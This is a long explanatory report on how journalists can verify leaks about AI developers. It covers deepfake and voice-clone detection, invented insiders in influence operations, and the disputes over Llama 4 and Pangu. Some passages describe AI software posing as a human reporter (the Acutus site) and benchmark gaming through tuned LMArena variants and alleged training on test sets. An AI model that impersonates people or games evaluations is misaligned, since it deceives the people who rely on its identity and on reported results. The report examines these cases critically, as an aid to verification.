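But NPR scored only 62% on TextFake, against fakes from the same generator. File formats may explain much of the gap. The generated images in TextRich were PNG files, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. The two formats differ at the pixel level, so NPR may partly have been telling them apart. When Wang and colleagues applied moderate JPEG compression to the images, NPR detected almost no fakes in any category.

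Interface screenshots are the part of TextRich closest to a leaked dashboard or chat window. The vision-language model Qwen3.5-27B classified 80.5% of them correctly. It caught 614 of 1,000 fakes and mistook 5 of 1,000 real screenshots for fakes. But the real screenshots came from a public collection of mobile app designs, and a company's internal tools may look quite different.

The same model did badly on tables. It caught only 69 of 1,000 fakes and wrongly rejected 111 real tables, so its "fake" verdicts were wrong more often than right. This weakness matters for verifying leaks about AI developers, because the results of a suppressed safety test would often come as a table.

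### What an 80% accurate detector does to the odds

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 tips, each with an image attached. Fifty are genuine, and the other 950 are fabricated with AI-generated images. The newsroom's detector correctly classifies 80% of real images and 80% of fake ones, so it passes 40 of the genuine tips and 190 of the fabricated ones. Of the 230 tips that pass, about 17% are genuine.

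The odds formula gives the same answer. The prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053 and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4, so the posterior odds are 0.21. An editor who reads only what the detector passes has far less to read but misses one genuine leak in five, and most of what the editor does read is still fabricated.

Detectors with the same accuracy on an evenly split test can differ in how often they reject real images and pass fakes. One that passes 98% of real images and catches 62% of fakes also averages 80%. It would pass 49 genuine tips and 361 fabricated ones, so a tip that passed would have only a 12% chance of being genuine. But it would reject only one genuine tip and 589 fabricated ones.

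This second detector resembles most of those in the TextFake table and is probably the more useful of the two. The newsroom could treat a rejection as a serious warning and a pass as almost no evidence. Relying on rejections would still be unsafe for compressed files or photographs of screens, where the rate of false rejections can be far higher than 2%.

### Identity documents and internal memos

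Expert examination gives more encouraging results, at least for identity documents. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (January 2026), Vinogradov used publicly available models to generate fake cards from scratch, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace portraits and add text. He then examined the results as a document examiner would.

Many of the edited cards looked plausible at first glance but failed on close inspection. The models smoothed away fine security patterns and made tiny lettering unreadable. Replacement portraits had a uniform digital grain instead of the irregular dots an inkjet printer leaves. Some edits also damaged parts of the card outside the requested change.

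Vinogradov's study is a qualitative assessment by one person, with no blind comparison or error count. He warns that the telltale details disappear in blurred, compressed or badly lit pictures. Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, tested automatic checks on synthetic identity cards that the software had not seen. Even the best publicly available models accepted more than a quarter of the cards as genuine.

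Criminals have exploited such weaknesses. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, a service that sold more than 10,000 fake documents for about $15 each that could pass identity checks on major platforms. Vinogradov suspects that OnlyFake mostly inserted new details into existing templates and used AI only for parts such as the portrait. The two studies are compatible if a forged passport can pass a website's check but be caught by an examiner who has a sharp image.

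Internal memos are much easier to forge than passports. Governments design passports to be hard to copy, using special inks, holograms and fine printed patterns, and examiners know what a real one should look like. A memo is ordinary text in an ordinary font, with no security pattern that an AI generator might blur. If an employee exported it from a word processor, it has no ink or paper to examine, and a forger with the same software can produce an identical page.

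An expert can then judge only the contents, as the former ride-sharing engineer did with the 18-page Uber paper. That works when the forger knows little about the company, but it will work less well against someone who has collected its published papers, job titles and project names.

A staff badge may have a chip or a hologram, but a photograph does not show whether the chip works, and most reporters have no genuine badge to compare it with. For identity documents, Vinogradov suggests asking for a short video in which the holder tilts the card to show whether the hologram changes as it should. A reporter could ask a source to do the same with a badge, provided the background and the source's hands reveal nothing identifying.

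### Messages written by AI

Text detectors assess whether a passage resembles machine writing more than human writing. The specialised tools disagreed when The Verge tested the delivery-app confession. According to the extract on Slashdot, Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated the post as likely to be AI-generated, while ZeroGPT and QuillBot classed it as human.

Taking a majority vote of the tools would not help much, because some are better than others and similar tools tend to make similar mistakes. Retellings can also easily leave out the disagreement. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* opened by reporting that online detectors and AI assistants had flagged the post and the badge as likely AI-generated, without mentioning there that any tool disagreed.

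A message that AI wrote may still be true, because an honest insider may use a model to disguise their writing style. Suppose that half of genuine insiders do this and that 90% of fabricators use AI to write their messages. If a perfect detector finds that AI wrote a message, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56, which lowers the chance that the leak is genuine from, say, 50% to 36%. If nearly all genuine insiders used AI this way, the finding would provide almost no evidence.

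Employees of AI developers presumably use their companies' models to draft routine memos, so a leaked memo can be both machine-written and genuine.

### Cloned voices

A recording of an executive speaking at a private meeting would also make a persuasive leak, and a single public interview supplies enough of the executive's voice to forge one. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-source voice-cloning models and found that the clones improved rapidly as the sample of the real voice grew to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, and only slowly after that.

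Most listeners will accept a good voice clone as the person it imitates. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, using two short recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener answered "same person" about 80% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11%, so listeners were not giving that answer to every pair.

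Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier listening studies, many of which found accuracies between 60% and 80%. In one, participants heard a clone of a university professor they knew and recognised it as a clone only 37% of the time. This is a single result, but it suggests that a reporter should not rely on an employee's assurance that a recording sounds like their boss.

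In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), Müller and Choong repeated a listening game that Müller first ran for a 2021 study. Players hear a clip, decide whether it is real, and then learn the answer.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Voice systems tested | 13 | 138 |
| Players' accuracy on fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Players' accuracy on genuine speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |
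| Software detector's accuracy | 95.5% | 94.5% |

Between 2021 and 2026, players stayed about as good at catching fakes but became much more likely to reject genuine speech, which made their judgments less useful as evidence. In 2021 they were 2.7 times as likely to judge a clip genuine when it was genuine as when it was fake, and by 2026 that ratio had fallen to 2.2. When listeners doubt a genuine leaked recording, the person recorded benefits.

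Müller and Choong interpret the change as growing scepticism, which is plausible but not certain. The players were mostly young volunteers. The genuine clips in 2026 also came from several collections, including one of recordings found online, and some may have been harder to judge than those in the earlier study.

Players' accuracy on fakes was steady overall but differed greatly between voice systems. They were right about 75% of the clips from one older type of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. The second figure is almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues found with ElevenLabs, the kind of service a forger would probably use. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also found that listeners tended to label clones as human. People can therefore be too suspicious of genuine recordings and still accept the best fakes.

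Practice makes a small difference. Müller and Choong's players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds, and those who had played more than 15 were right 71% of the time. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to fake speech without making them better at identifying it. Sun, Yang and Lyu conclude in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) that unaided listening is not enough in realistic conditions.

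### Voice detectors on compressed and telephone audio

Müller and Choong's detector was 94.5% accurate, far better than anything listeners achieved, but a newsroom should expect lower accuracy. The detector reached only about 84% on systems that produce speech piece by piece, as a language model produces text, and about 85% on diffusion systems, which gradually turn noise into speech. It was trained partly on public data, and the clips in the game also came from public collections, so its training data may have included some of the same voices or systems.

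Leaked recordings are also rarely clean. An insider might record a meeting on a phone in a pocket and send the file through a messaging app, which compresses it. Listeners won't notice the detail that compression discards, but it includes some of the traces a detector needs. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that compression sharply worsens detection, even for detectors that otherwise handle difficult audio well.

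The worst results came from neural codecs, which compress speech with one neural network and rebuild it with another. Many voice generators use the same kind of network for their final step. A genuine recording that has passed through a neural codec is therefore partly machine-made, and a detector trained to find the codec's traces can mistake it for a fake. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that this can happen even when the recording still sounds good, and proposes a codec that keeps more of the evidence, which would help only if phone makers and messaging services adopted it.

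Another approach is to look for features of speech that survive compression. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares four families of features across seven codec and transmission conditions. One small set, which describes the first formant (the lowest of the resonances that give each vowel its sound), held up well. The study presents these measurements as a way for an expert to explain why a recording seems fake, since alone they detect fakes less accurately than the best systems.

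A source might also speak to a reporter through voice-changing software so that colleagues cannot recognise them. A good detector would correctly flag the voice as synthetic, even though the speaker was a real employee.

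## False insiders: how the identity is built and who has reason to build it

A detector examines a file, but a forger can also invent the person who supplies it. The delivery-app hoaxer used only a new Reddit account, a fake badge and a plausible reason for hiding their name. More patient forgers also prepare a face, an account with a history, other people who vouch for the source and a publication that repeats the story. The cases below mostly involve invented publicists, reporters, witnesses and ordinary users, but a forger could invent an employee of an AI developer in the same way.

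### A name and a face

In July 2026 a journalist at Futurism received an email about a wellness app called RiseGuide from June Barton, a supposed publicist at a firm named VectorGuideHQ. The email offered an account and a call with the founder, and a second email followed when the journalist didn't reply. In *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes how she discovered that Barton did not exist. When she opened Barton's profile picture at full size, she saw the watermark of a website that supplies AI-generated faces. VectorGuideHQ's web address redirected to Movchan Agency, a public relations firm based in Britain that was using a roster of invented publicists.

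RiseGuide is a real company and was the agency's client. Its founder, Oleksandr Matsiuk, told Harrison Dupré that he had not known about the practice. A journalist who checked only that the company existed and that its founder would take a call would have found nothing wrong. The agency could also easily have avoided the clues that exposed Barton by cropping the picture and putting a simple page at VectorGuideHQ's address.

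A generated face usually has no earlier copy online, so searching for the picture finds nothing. If a forger borrows a real person's identity instead, a search finds a real career. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a sham research institute whose website credited an article on migration to Kate Howell and showed her photograph. Howell is a professor of food chemistry in Australia. The operators had copied the article from the Migration Policy Institute, and one of its three real authors is Kate Hooper, so they may have used Howell's identity by mistake.

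Someone could pose as an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic by taking a name from the author list of a published paper. A reporter who checked the name would find a genuine publication record. This would prove that the engineer exists, but not that the engineer is sending the messages.

### An account with a past

In the OpenAI advertisement hoax, the Reddit user's old posts about a bookkeeping business made the story hard to believe. A forger with more time can invent a past that fits the story. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of how people do this, because the operators of one campaign had asked ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports.

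These operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One of their reports explained how to run accounts on Facebook. They wanted each account to have a trustworthy personality and a daily life, and they planned to start with posts on lifestyle and current affairs. The accounts would then interact with one another, and the operators would keep backups in case Facebook removed some.

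The age of an anonymous leaker's account is weaker evidence than it looks. Frightened employees usually create a new account, as a hoaxer would, so a new account hardly changes the odds that the leaker is real. An old account that mentions the right employer, city and job is also weak evidence, though it would reassure many readers. A forger has good reason to supply those details, while a real insider has good reason to keep them off an account used for leaking. An account's history is most useful when it contradicts the source's story.

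### People and publications that vouch for the source

Forgers can also invent the colleagues who confirm a story. Suppose three anonymous accounts claiming to be co-workers back up 10% of genuine leaks, and fabricators arrange the same support for 20% of fake ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, so this support would lower a leak's chance of being genuine from 50% to 33%. Fake leaks could plausibly get more of this support because real colleagues risk their jobs by speaking up, while one forger can write all three comments in a few minutes. Support from people whose employment a reporter can verify, like the two Anthropic employees who answered Jacob Coxon, is much stronger evidence.

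A publication takes more work to invent. The International Burke Institute, the sham institute that borrowed Howell's name, had a website that gave an address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI examined 36 of the articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The copying probably made the site more convincing, because a visitor who read a few articles would have found real scholarship.

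The institute also published an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. People who were very likely from Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute's work, some of which came from accounts posing as ordinary readers. They told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But one article on the website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the German nickname for the country's coalition of red, yellow and green parties, so the writer had presumably used machine translation.

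A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, although OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators. If they did, even a reporter who insisted on meeting someone from the institute might have been able to. Most of the posts still attracted few views.

### Hijacked accounts

Someone who takes over a real employee's account gets the name, face, history and professional contacts at once. In June 2023 scammers seized the X account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and used it to advertise a fake cryptocurrency token. In 2024 similar advertisements appeared on the accounts of other OpenAI staff, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and in September on the company's press account.

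The scammers wanted money and did not try to fake a leak. The same access would have let them post a false confession about a safety test or announce a model that did not exist. Such a public post would probably not last long, because the account's real owner and their colleagues would see it and object. But it would suit someone who needed people to believe a claim for only an hour or two, for example to profit from a fall in a share price.

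Private messages are more dangerous. A hijacker could write to a reporter from an engineer's account and then delete the conversation, and the engineer might never notice. The reporter would see the right name, several years of ordinary posts and perhaps earlier messages with the engineer. All of this is good evidence of who owns the account, but very weak evidence of who is using it. The reporter can check by contacting the engineer another way, such as by phone.

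### Storm-1516 and its staged whistleblowers

Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, has combined most of these methods since at least August 2023. French government investigators attributed 77 campaigns to it up to early March 2025. Thirty-five attacked Ukraine and its leaders, and the other 42 mainly targeted Western politicians, elections and the exiled Russian opposition.

A campaign often begins with a video in which a supposed whistleblower makes an accusation. The investigators believe that more than half the campaigns used amateur actors. In September 2023, for instance, a woman who said she worked at Cartier's New York shop claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, spent more than a million dollars there. Fact-checkers concluded that she was a student who had lived in St Petersburg. She was a false insider in the strict sense, since her story depended on her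 working at the shop.

From early 2024 the operators also used AI to generate faces and voices, so a fake whistleblower could appear without a disguise. In one video from October 2024, a man falsely accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of sexually assaulting him when he was a pupil. The man named in the video really had attended the school where Walz taught, so anyone who looked him up would have confirmed that part of the story. The operators may have built the fake from his photographs.

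In 45 of the 77 campaigns, the operators first released the material through throwaway accounts. Three YouTube accounts they used in September 2023 were created on the same day a year earlier, which suggests that the operators bought them together. For a video about toxic waste in Ukraine, they invented a freelance environmental journalist called Jules Vincent. His X account dated from 2018 and began posting about ecology twelve days before the video appeared. It kept posting until early December, about a week after the video, then gradually went silent. In another campaign, a false witness spent several days answering questions from Reddit users.

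The operators then arranged for a publication to repeat the accusation. In at least half the campaigns, they placed articles in foreign news outlets, mostly in Africa and the Middle East, and probably paid for them. *The South African*, a news website, admitted that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to run a false story about Germany taking in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. People spreading the accusation could then cite a news outlet instead of an anonymous video.

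More copies appeared on CopyCop, a network of over 290 invented news sites run by John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Russia. AI tools reword real news to fill these sites, some of which use the names of old local newspapers. More than a hundred of the sites carried the accusation against Walz. Anyone who searched for confirmation could find plenty of articles, but all depended on the same accusation. These articles should not have changed anyone's opinion, because the network would have published them whether or not the accusation was true.

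France is one of Storm-1516's targets, but it is not alone in blaming Russia. The US Treasury sanctioned several of the operators at the end of 2024. The quality of the fakes varied, and many of the supposed English and French speakers had strong Eastern European accents. One video showed a forged newspaper article dated after the video's release. Several of the stories still reached very large audiences.

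### Real emails mixed with forgeries

Hackers who have broken into an organisation can also start from its real documents and add forged ones, as in the 2017 leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails. That leak came shortly before a legal ban on campaigning took effect, so the campaign had little time to respond.

Some of the false material may have come from Macron's own staff. Mounir Mahjoubi, who ran the campaign's digital operation, said his team had set up accounts with false content as traps for the hackers. An AI developer that expected a break-in could do the same, or give each employee it suspected of leaking a slightly different version of a document. A forged document in a leak therefore does not prove that the leaker forged it.

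Confirming that some of the emails in a leak are real does not confirm the rest. If a leak contains 1,000 emails and 10 are forged, a reporter who checks 20 at random has about an 82% chance of missing every forgery. The forgeries may well be the most newsworthy emails, because a forger would have little reason to invent dull ones. It makes more sense to check the emails that a story depends on.

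### Fake users who complained about OpenAI

False claims about an AI developer do not always need a false insider. From late 2025, a group of X accounts posted variations on the complaint that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. The people behind these accounts posed as users, which required no badge, document or technical knowledge because anyone can plausibly claim to use ChatGPT.

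OpenAI linked the complaints to a campaign it called "Tech and Tariffs". The campaign's operators had used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons criticising American trade and technology policy. They wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, and their vocabulary resembled that of people connected with China's public security system.

The evidence connecting the two groups is indirect, because OpenAI's models had not written any of the complaints about ChatGPT data. It comes from the accounts' behavior on X. Accounts that complained about their data repeatedly reposted and replied to Tech and Tariffs accounts, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably part of the same operation but could not establish which institution the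 operators worked for.

OpenAI was both the investigator and the target. Outsiders can look at the posts on X, but only OpenAI can examine the ChatGPT accounts that point to China. In its report, OpenAI calls the allegations "entirely false" but doesn't explain how it ruled out a breach. A company that had suffered a breach might also want to blame foreign trolls. X had already suspended the accounts independently, which supports OpenAI's view that they were fake. The suspensions don't settle whether any data was exposed, but posts from fake accounts are no reason to think it was.

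OpenAI found that most of the posts making these complaints got little or no engagement, and it saw no sign that large genuine accounts had spread the false claims. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* reported that the wider campaigns appeared to have had no effect.

The same OpenAI report describes a second Chinese campaign, in which operators posing as Americans complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories about power prices. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, told reporters, "The debate existed already." Many real Americans hold the same opinion for their own reasons, so exposing the impostors does not refute it.

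### An invented reporter and imitation critics

Fake identities have also appeared in domestic disputes over how to regulate AI. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email about an AI bill in Tennessee from Michael Chen, who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus, a news site launched the previous December. The email contained loaded questions and the full title of an article that supposedly did not exist yet, and Chen offered only a written interview.

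Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly software. He found nobody by that name associated with the site, which named no reporters or editors. The text detector Pangram classified the email as entirely AI-generated, along with 69% of the site's 94 articles. It classified another 28% of the articles as partly AI-generated.

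The website's code is much better evidence than the detector. Anyone who opened the site in a browser also received parts of its hidden editing interface, including a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site also exposed its editing records, which contained the original AI wording of some passages. In the typical article, the last correction came 44 seconds after the first, and publication followed 10 seconds later. The automated reviewer's final verdict on 42 of the articles was that they needed revision.

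The site nevertheless persuaded at least one real expert to take part. Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, wrote on LinkedIn that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a publication by "a number of independent journalists". His name gave the site some real authority. Several articles also quoted unnamed Republican staffers or strategists whose opinions suited whichever interest the article favoured. Johnston suspects that the site's operators supplied at least some of these quotations themselves, which would mean they invented anonymous insiders without having to create accounts for them.

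Johnston connected the site to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. The firm's president had shared the site's articles and was a source in one of them, and many articles promoted the interests of the firm's clients. One client was Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, and campaigns for policies that favour the AI industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have given it $25 million.

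Most of these links are circumstantial, and Johnston says the same political network had targeted him personally. But Leading the Future's reply supports part of his account by confirming that one of its contractors used Acutus. The newsletter Obsolete quotes the group as saying that it had not known about the site and that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". The group also said it had ended the vendor's contract. Its reply is not evidence that Leading the Future or OpenAI ordered or paid for the articles.

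Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) notes that the site had almost no readers even before Johnston exposed it, and that it was still online in August but had published nothing since the exposure. An invented reporter could still seriously harm a real insider. An employee looking for a journalist to trust might send their name and documents to whoever runs the software. Chen is known only to have asked for comments, but someone who wanted to identify leakers could use the same system.

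Another group went further and imitated its opponents. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz linked Build American AI, the non-profit arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to take opposite sides in the argument about AI. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them. According to Obsolete, one of John Doomer's posts showed an assault rifle, and another compared Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to a caterpillar that murders insects. The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman. People associated with the super PAC later blamed this kind of language for attacks on his property.

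Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Build American AI eventually admitted that an "outside vendor" was behind multiple accounts that Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed. The admission is strong evidence of who ran the accounts, since the group had no reason to invent such an embarrassing connection, but it does not show whether anyone at the group approved the posts. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that AI advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, the practice of disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

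Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's money supported any of this. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was one of them. A spokesperson for Leading the Future said neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been thinking of the Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future, which funds his group. OpenAI describes that gift as personal. There are so many organisations between the donor and the fake account that each can plausibly say it didn't know what the next was doing.

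### Who might pose as an employee of an AI developer

None of the invented people in these campaigns claimed to work for an AI developer. The closest case is the February hoax about an OpenAI advertisement, and nobody has publicly identified who created that hoax. The examples show that governments and political contractors are willing to invent people, and some do so to influence arguments about AI, but they are not evidence that a government or a rival company has already planted a false insider.

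Several groups would have a motive to invent an insider. OpenAI argues that China has made AI a national priority and compares the complaints about ChatGPT with earlier Chinese campaigns against foreign mining companies. In 2022, for example, fake accounts attacked the Australian company Lynas over a planned rare earths plant in Texas. This history makes more fake complaints fairly likely, but it is weaker evidence that China would attempt a convincing false insider, which would require far more knowledge of the company.

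A rival developer could gain customers or staff from a false story about a failed safety test, but it would risk lawsuits and a scandal if anyone traced the story to it. An investor who had bet against a company's shares might need people to believe the story only until the market closed. Campaigners for stricter regulation could benefit from the same story, and an opponent of regulation could benefit from a false insider who was easy to expose. All the domestic cases above involve the industry's side, but the Midas Project, which uncovered much of the evidence, exists to investigate AI companies and is less likely to look for fakes among their critics.

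Inferring who paid for a campaign from who benefited is also risky. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a network of accounts to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The accounts promoted the chipmaker Nvidia, defended its chief executive and attacked limits on chip exports. Nvidia benefits from such posts, but so do its investors and anyone else who wants fewer limits on exports.

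Motive does little to separate fake leaks from real ones, because a rival benefits from a damaging leak whether or not it is true. If a competitor would gain from 90% of fabricated leaks and 90% of genuine ones, knowing that a competitor gains doesn't change the odds that a leak is fake (a likelihood ratio of 1). Motive would become useful only alongside evidence connecting the competitor to the leak, such as a payment or a shared web address.

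People have already used this kind of suspicion against a real insider. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his posts spread so widely that some suspected an organised campaign. Obsolete replied that no such campaign could attract so many views in a day. That argument is plausible given the failure of the fake accounts described above, although some of Storm-1516's stories reached very large audiences.

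## Insider claims that companies denied: Llama 4 and Huawei Pangu

A reporter who cannot tell whether a source is an insider can sometimes test the claim instead. In 2025 anonymous people accused two AI developers of misleading the public about their models. In April someone wrote that managers at Meta had suggested cheating on the tests for Llama 4. In July an outside group, and then a self-described employee, accused Huawei of building a model on top of one from Alibaba. Both companies denied the accusations, and the accusers' identities remain unconfirmed.

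### The Llama 4 post

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. The next day, someone who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 posted on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum based in North America. The poster said that the model was still far behind the best open models after repeated training, and that company leaders had therefore suggested mixing test sets from several benchmarks into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, so a model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable.

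Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives a longer translation. In it, the author adds that Meta might stop investing if the team missed a deadline at the end of April. The author also says they resigned and asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report, and that they heard Meta's vice-president of AI had resigned for the same reason.

The post soon reached Reddit, where readers doubted that it was authentic, according to VentureBeat. The post said that leaders had suggested using test sets, but as the allegation spread, it became a claim that Meta had trained on them. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI organisation, denied that claim, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He didn't say whether anyone had suggested it. If leaders made the suggestion and the team refused, both the post and the denial could be accurate.

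### The version on LMArena

Other people soon found a problem unrelated to the anonymous author's claims. Meta had advertised Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that the score belonged to a version Meta had "optimized for conversationality", not the one it had released. Ethan Mollick compared answers from the two versions and wrote that "They aren't close." Meta had disclosed the difference by calling the LMArena model an "experimental chat version" in its own announcement, though many readers would have missed it.

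*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists more than a dozen private models on LMArena, with code names such as "kronus" and "polus", whose answers identified them as Llama or as trained by Meta. Such answers can be wrong, but this many matching ones are fairly good evidence that Meta made the models. Testing many versions makes it easier to get a flattering score. If a company tests 20 equally good versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

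Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times as he was leaving the company that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had raised its scores by using different models for different benchmarks. This is good evidence because LeCun was a senior insider speaking under his own name. But he did not run the team that built Llama 4, and he disagreed with Meta's reliance on language models. The practice he described is also closer to the LMArena finding than to training on test sets.

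| Part of the post or rumour | Other evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 was far behind the best open models | In a user's test, Maverick scored 16% on 225 coding tasks, well below DeepSeek V3 | Supported for the released model; Meta's internal results are unknown |
| Leaders wanted results that looked presentable | The special LMArena version and LeCun's remark | Partly supported |
| Leaders suggested mixing in test sets | None | Unproven |
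| Meta trained on test sets | Al-Dahle denied it; LeCun described something else | Unproven |
| Investment depended on an April deadline | None | Unproven |
| A vice-president resigned over the practice | Joelle Pineau, vice-president of research, had announced her departure the week before, but praised her managers and promoted the release | A vice-president was leaving; the reason is unproven |
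| The author worked on Llama 4 and resigned | None | Unproven |

The supported parts are also the ones an outsider could most easily have guessed. Pineau's departure was public, and users were already complaining about the model when the post appeared. Confirming these parts makes it only slightly more likely that the author was an insider.

Outsiders could look for signs that Meta trained on test questions by rewording the questions, or writing new ones of the same difficulty, and seeing whether the released model's score fell sharply. A sharp fall would suggest that the model had memorised the originals. It would not show that anyone had added them to the training data deliberately, because benchmark questions circulate online and can get in by accident.

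### How the Pangu fingerprint works

On 30 June 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can study it directly. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argued that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B despite claiming to have trained it from scratch.

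They suspected upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of a finished model into several "experts" and continues training. The new model uses only some of the experts for each word. Upcycling can leave the attention mechanism, which controls how the model relates words to one another, largely unchanged, so the team looked there.

Each layer of such a model has four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. The method compares them in four steps:

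1. Calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in each matrix. This gives four lists for each model, with one value per layer.
2. Subtract each list's mean from its values and divide by the list's own standard deviation. Only the pattern of rises and falls across the layers remains.
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its lists to the same length by interpolation.
4. Calculate the correlation between matching lists. A correlation of 1 means that the two patterns are identical, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

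The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. These average 0.927, the figure news reports quoted. In a wider comparison of twelve models, most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Yoon and colleagues also checked models whose origins were public. Nvidia's Nemotron kept almost the same pattern as the Llama model it came from, and two models that volunteers had derived from Qwen2.5-7B kept almost the same pattern as Qwen. The closest parallel was a model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and its pattern also remained very similar.

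### How much the correlation proves

A correlation of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any two sequences that rise steadily can correlate highly. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16, for example, have a correlation of 0.98. If the standard deviations in two independent models both rise smoothly from the first layer to the last, their correlation will be high too. The figure should be compared with those for other pairs of models, and some pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family reached about 0.9. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, many of them between related models. The paper does not estimate how often its method would lead to a false accusation against an independent developer.

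zhangxinyue (2025), in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, reports that some commenters thought standard deviations were too weak a test. The same article mentions another clue, a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The notice shows that Huawei reused Qwen code, which the licence may well allow. It does not show that Huawei reused Qwen's weights.

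The paper is careless. It gives Huawei's claimed training data as 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in one place and 15 trillion in another. Three of its references, supposedly to unrelated papers from different months, have catalogue numbers ending in 01234, 01235 and 01236. Real papers would hardly ever form such a sequence, so these references were probably made up, perhaps by a language model. They are a good reason to distrust the paper's account of earlier research, but they matter much less for the 0.927, which anyone with the two sets of weights can recalculate.

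Nobody appears to have published a formal reproduction or refutation of that figure. Bin Adil and Aamir write in *modelDNA* (2026) that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute. They have since released a free tool that combines HonestAGI's measure with three others. It reads a small sample of a model's weights and runs in about two minutes on a laptop.

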